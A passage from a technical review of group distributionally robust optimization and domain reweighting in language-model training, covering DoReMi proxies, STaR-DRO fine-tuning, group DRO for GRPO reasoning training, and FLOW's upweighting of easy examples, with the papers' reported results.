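At 1 billion parameters, the proxy did not beat the baseline on any domain, and its worst-domain loss was higher. Group DRO therefore levelled down, making easy domains worse without helping the hardest one. Its weights still produced a useful mixture for ordinary training.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from weighting the loss instead of resampling the text. The proxy draws equally from all 22 domains, so each supplies about 4.5% of its examples. In the 280-million-parameter run, Pile-CC supplied that same small share but had an average weight of 61%. Resampling gives a heavily weighted domain more distinct text, whereas weighting the loss makes larger updates from the same amount. Loss weighting can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller proxy was trained in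 the same way and beat its baseline on most domains.

The best weights also seem to depend on the setup. A proxy with 1 billion parameters gave the largest increase in weight to a different collection of web text. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on small GPT-2 models and text from seven domains. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 35.4% with equal domain weights, 36.5% with DoReMi, 37.2% with a method that weights text by its current loss, and 37.9% with their own method. They argue that grouping text by source may not match the distinctions that matter for a model, so their method groups passages that move the parameters in similar directions.

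### A short test of a smoother update

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates the domain weights differently. Its algorithm penalizes unequal weights and extrapolates from the latest change. For example, if a domain's weight has just risen from 0.20 to 0.25, the next model update can use 0.30. The paper proves that the resulting worst-group loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, but only for a single artificial neuron.

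They also tried the update on Sheared-LLaMA, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that other researchers had made by removing parts of a larger model. They continued its pretraining on RedPajama, a public collection of text. The baseline, labeled "DoReMi" in the results table, was dynamic batch loading, the weighting method from the original Sheared-LLaMA work. The two runs differed only in the rule for updating the domain weights.

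After 92.4 million training tokens, average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.9% with the new update and 48.9% with the baseline. The new update did better on six tasks, worse on four, and tied on one. Most of the lead came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the new update scored 63.6% and the baseline 56.4%. Without BoolQ, the average lead shrinks from 0.96 points to 0.34.

Cao and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary exploration. It used less than a thousandth as many tokens as a DoReMi run, and it compared two adaptive methods without a fixed mixture as a control. The results are task accuracies, which do not show whether performance on any domain got worse.

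### How STaR-DRO treats easier groups

*STaR-DRO*, from April 2026, applies group weighting to fine-tuning. Group DRO's weights add up to 1, so raising the weight of a hard group lowers the weights of the others. If one of nine equally weighted groups rises from 11% to 50%, the other eight fall to about 6% each. *STaR-DRO* argues that this can sacrifice useful training on easier groups.

Its remedy has seven steps:

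1. Compute each group's average loss in the current batch. An example that belongs to several groups counts fractionally toward each.
2. Smooth these losses over time, so that one unusual batch has little effect.
3. Divide them by the batch's average. A value above 1 then means that a group is harder than average.
4. Raise the group weights according to these relative losses.
5. Subtract a common threshold from the transformed weights and set any negative results to zero. Unlike in ordinary group DRO, a group's weight can then be exactly zero.
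6. Convert each weight $q_g$ into a multiplier between 1 and a ceiling $U$. With $G$ groups, the multiplier is

$$m_g = 1 + (U-1)\left(\frac{G q_g - 1}{G-1}\right)^{0.75}$$

if $q_g$ is above $1/G$, and 1 otherwise.

7. Multiply each example's loss by the average multiplier of its groups, then divide the total by the sum of the multipliers.

The division in the last step lowers the relative weight of easier groups, even though no multiplier is below 1. In the example with nine groups and a ceiling of 10, the hard group's multiplier is about 5.8. If a batch contains one example from each group, the hard example gets 42% of the total weight and each of the others gets 7%, down from 11% with equal weights. The 7% share is close to the 6% under group DRO. A ceiling of 30, the highest in the experiments, would reduce it to 4%.

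Unlike group DRO, STaR-DRO limits how little one example can count relative to another. With multipliers capped at 10, every example counts at least a tenth as much as any other. STaR-DRO also differs from group DRO in starting from ordinary training, because equal group weights give every example a multiplier of 1.

### Results for easy and hard groups

The researchers tested the method on messages between patients and clinicians. The models had to label each sentence's purpose, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and quote the words that supported the label. The nine main labels also served as the groups, and the training set had 1,268 sentences. Both group methods began reweighting in the second of three passes through the data. The figures are F1 scores for the main labels, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the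 model finds.

| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Group DRO lowered the score by about 2 points on the three smallest of the four models. STaR-DRO raised it by 1 to 2 points on the three largest. The paper reports that STaR-DRO improved results on the main labels for all four models, but its table shows a drop of 0.08 points for the smallest.

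The results for individual groups are validation losses, not F1 scores. On the 70-billion-parameter model, STaR-DRO lowered the loss on all nine groups, most of all on partnership-building messages from patients, where it fell from 0.496 to 0.247. This group is hard even though it is the second most common, probably because its meaning is ambiguous. The easiest group, in which people give information about their social circumstances, improved least, by 0.5% to 17% depending on the model. Across eight models from three families, the loss rose in only 2 of 72 combinations of model and group.

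On the 3-billion-parameter model, group DRO and STaR-DRO both lowered the loss on rare groups from 0.313 to about 0.286. On common groups, group DRO lowered the loss from 0.358 to 0.332, and STaR-DRO lowered it to 0.309. Removing the multipliers raised the common-group loss to 0.346, so limiting the weights mainly helped common groups. Lower loss did not always mean better labels, since group DRO's overall F1 score fell even though its loss improved on both rare and common groups. Without F1 scores for each group, it is unclear which groups accounted for the drop.

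Regularization mattered here, as it did for image networks. A stronger penalty on parameter size lowered STaR-DRO's loss on all nine groups, by 0.016 on the easiest group and by 0.068 on partnership-building messages from patients.

### Reinforcement learning on problems grouped by difficulty

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (January 2026) applied group DRO to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful solutions more likely.

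Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard training method, uses "group" in a second sense, to mean several solutions to one problem. It scores each solution by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four solutions is right, it scores about +1.73 and the other three score about −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the problem contributes almost nothing to learning.

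For group DRO, Panaganti and colleagues group problems by their current difficulty for the model. They measure difficulty by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, and sort problems into ten levels, from level 0 (pass@8 below 10%) to level 9 (at least 90%). Problems change levels as the model improves, whereas group membership in Waterbirds is fixed.

Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO were tested separately. Prompt-GDRO multiplies the score of each solution by a weight for the problem's level, and this weight grows with the level's recent average loss. Rollout-GDRO changes the number of solutions per problem while keeping the overall average at four. In the analysis of Rollout-GDRO, the best number for each level is proportional to the square root of the variance in its training signal. If two equally common levels have variances of 4 and 1, their problems should get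 about 5.3 and 2.7 solutions.

Later in training, Prompt-GDRO's weights concentrated on levels 6 to 8 rather than simply on the hardest problems. At these levels, the model could already find a right answer in most sets of eight attempts. One reason may be that the scores for each problem add up to zero. Just after the model has written its solutions, a problem's average loss is close to zero, apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model. The loss that sets the weights therefore need not be highest on the hardest problems.

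The table covers three Qwen3 models trained on about 14,000 problems. The first two groups of columns give average accuracy on MATH 500, a relatively easy benchmark, and AIME, a much harder competition. The last group gives pass@8 across the benchmarks. P stands for Prompt-GDRO and R for Rollout-GDRO.

| Model size | MATH 500: GRPO / P / R | AIME: GRPO / P / R | Pass@8: GRPO / P / R |
|---|---|---|---|
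| 1.7 billion | 50.6 / 63.2 / 64.0 | 5.4 / 6.9 / 7.5 | 50.7 / 55.7 / 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 72.1 / 75.8 / 75.2 | 11.3 / 12.9 / 14.0 | 56.3 / 63.7 / 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 73.5 / 76.2 / 77.9 | 14.4 / 16.0 / 15.6 | 62.0 / 67.6 / 67.8 |

Both methods improved accuracy by more points on the easier benchmark than on the harder one, so there is no sign of a cost to easy problems at the benchmark level. However, the published comparison does not give accuracy for each of the ten difficulty levels. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can make results look better than they would at a fixed stopping point. In a separate test on MATH problems, worst-group accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

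### Favoring easy examples to prevent forgetting

Fine-tuning creates another kind of easy group: tasks that the model could already do but that are absent from the new training data. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, protect these abilities by reversing the usual weights. Before fine-tuning, their method, FLOW, measures the original model's loss $\ell_i$ on each new example and assigns the weight

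$$w_i = e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the median loss. An example with almost no loss gets a weight near 1, one at the median gets 0.37, and one at three times the median gets 0.05. The weights stay fixed during training. The idea is that easy examples require smaller changes to the model, so emphasizing them keeps it closer to its starting point.

Two language models were fine-tuned on 395,000 mathematics examples. The table gives their accuracy on the target task, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), and on three tests of abilities they had before fine-tuning. The parameter penalty is a simpler alternative that penalizes changes to the parameters' original values.

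| Model | Training | Mathematics | Common sense | General knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 24.5 | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| | ordinary | 63.4 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| | parameter penalty | 62.9 | 57.0 | 48.4 | 24.8 |
| | FLOW | 62.6 | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 26.0 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| | ordinary | 67.0 | 50.7 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| | parameter penalty | 66.9 | 53.6 | 51.3 | 33.6 |
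| | FLOW | 65.6 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 36.0 |

On Llama, ordinary fine-tuning cut coding accuracy by 20 points. FLOW cut it by only 2, but scored 1.4 points lower in mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning. The parameter penalty preserved nearly as much, so most of the benefit does not require favoring easy examples. FLOW reduced accuracy on the new task more for image classifiers. With a 50-layer network, it preserved 76.1% accuracy on the original ImageNet task, compared with 36.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it averaged 86.3% on six new datasets, compared with 91.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

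Sanyal and colleagues describe their weights as the opposite of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), and argue that emphasizing hard examples would encourage forgetting. Their main experiments do not include group DRO, so the results support the benefit of easy examples more directly than the harm from hard ones. In their analysis of a linear model, the weights slow learning in the direction that separates the old task's solution from the new one's. With enough training, the model would still reach the same solution as it would without the weights, so they reduce forgetting only if training stops before then.
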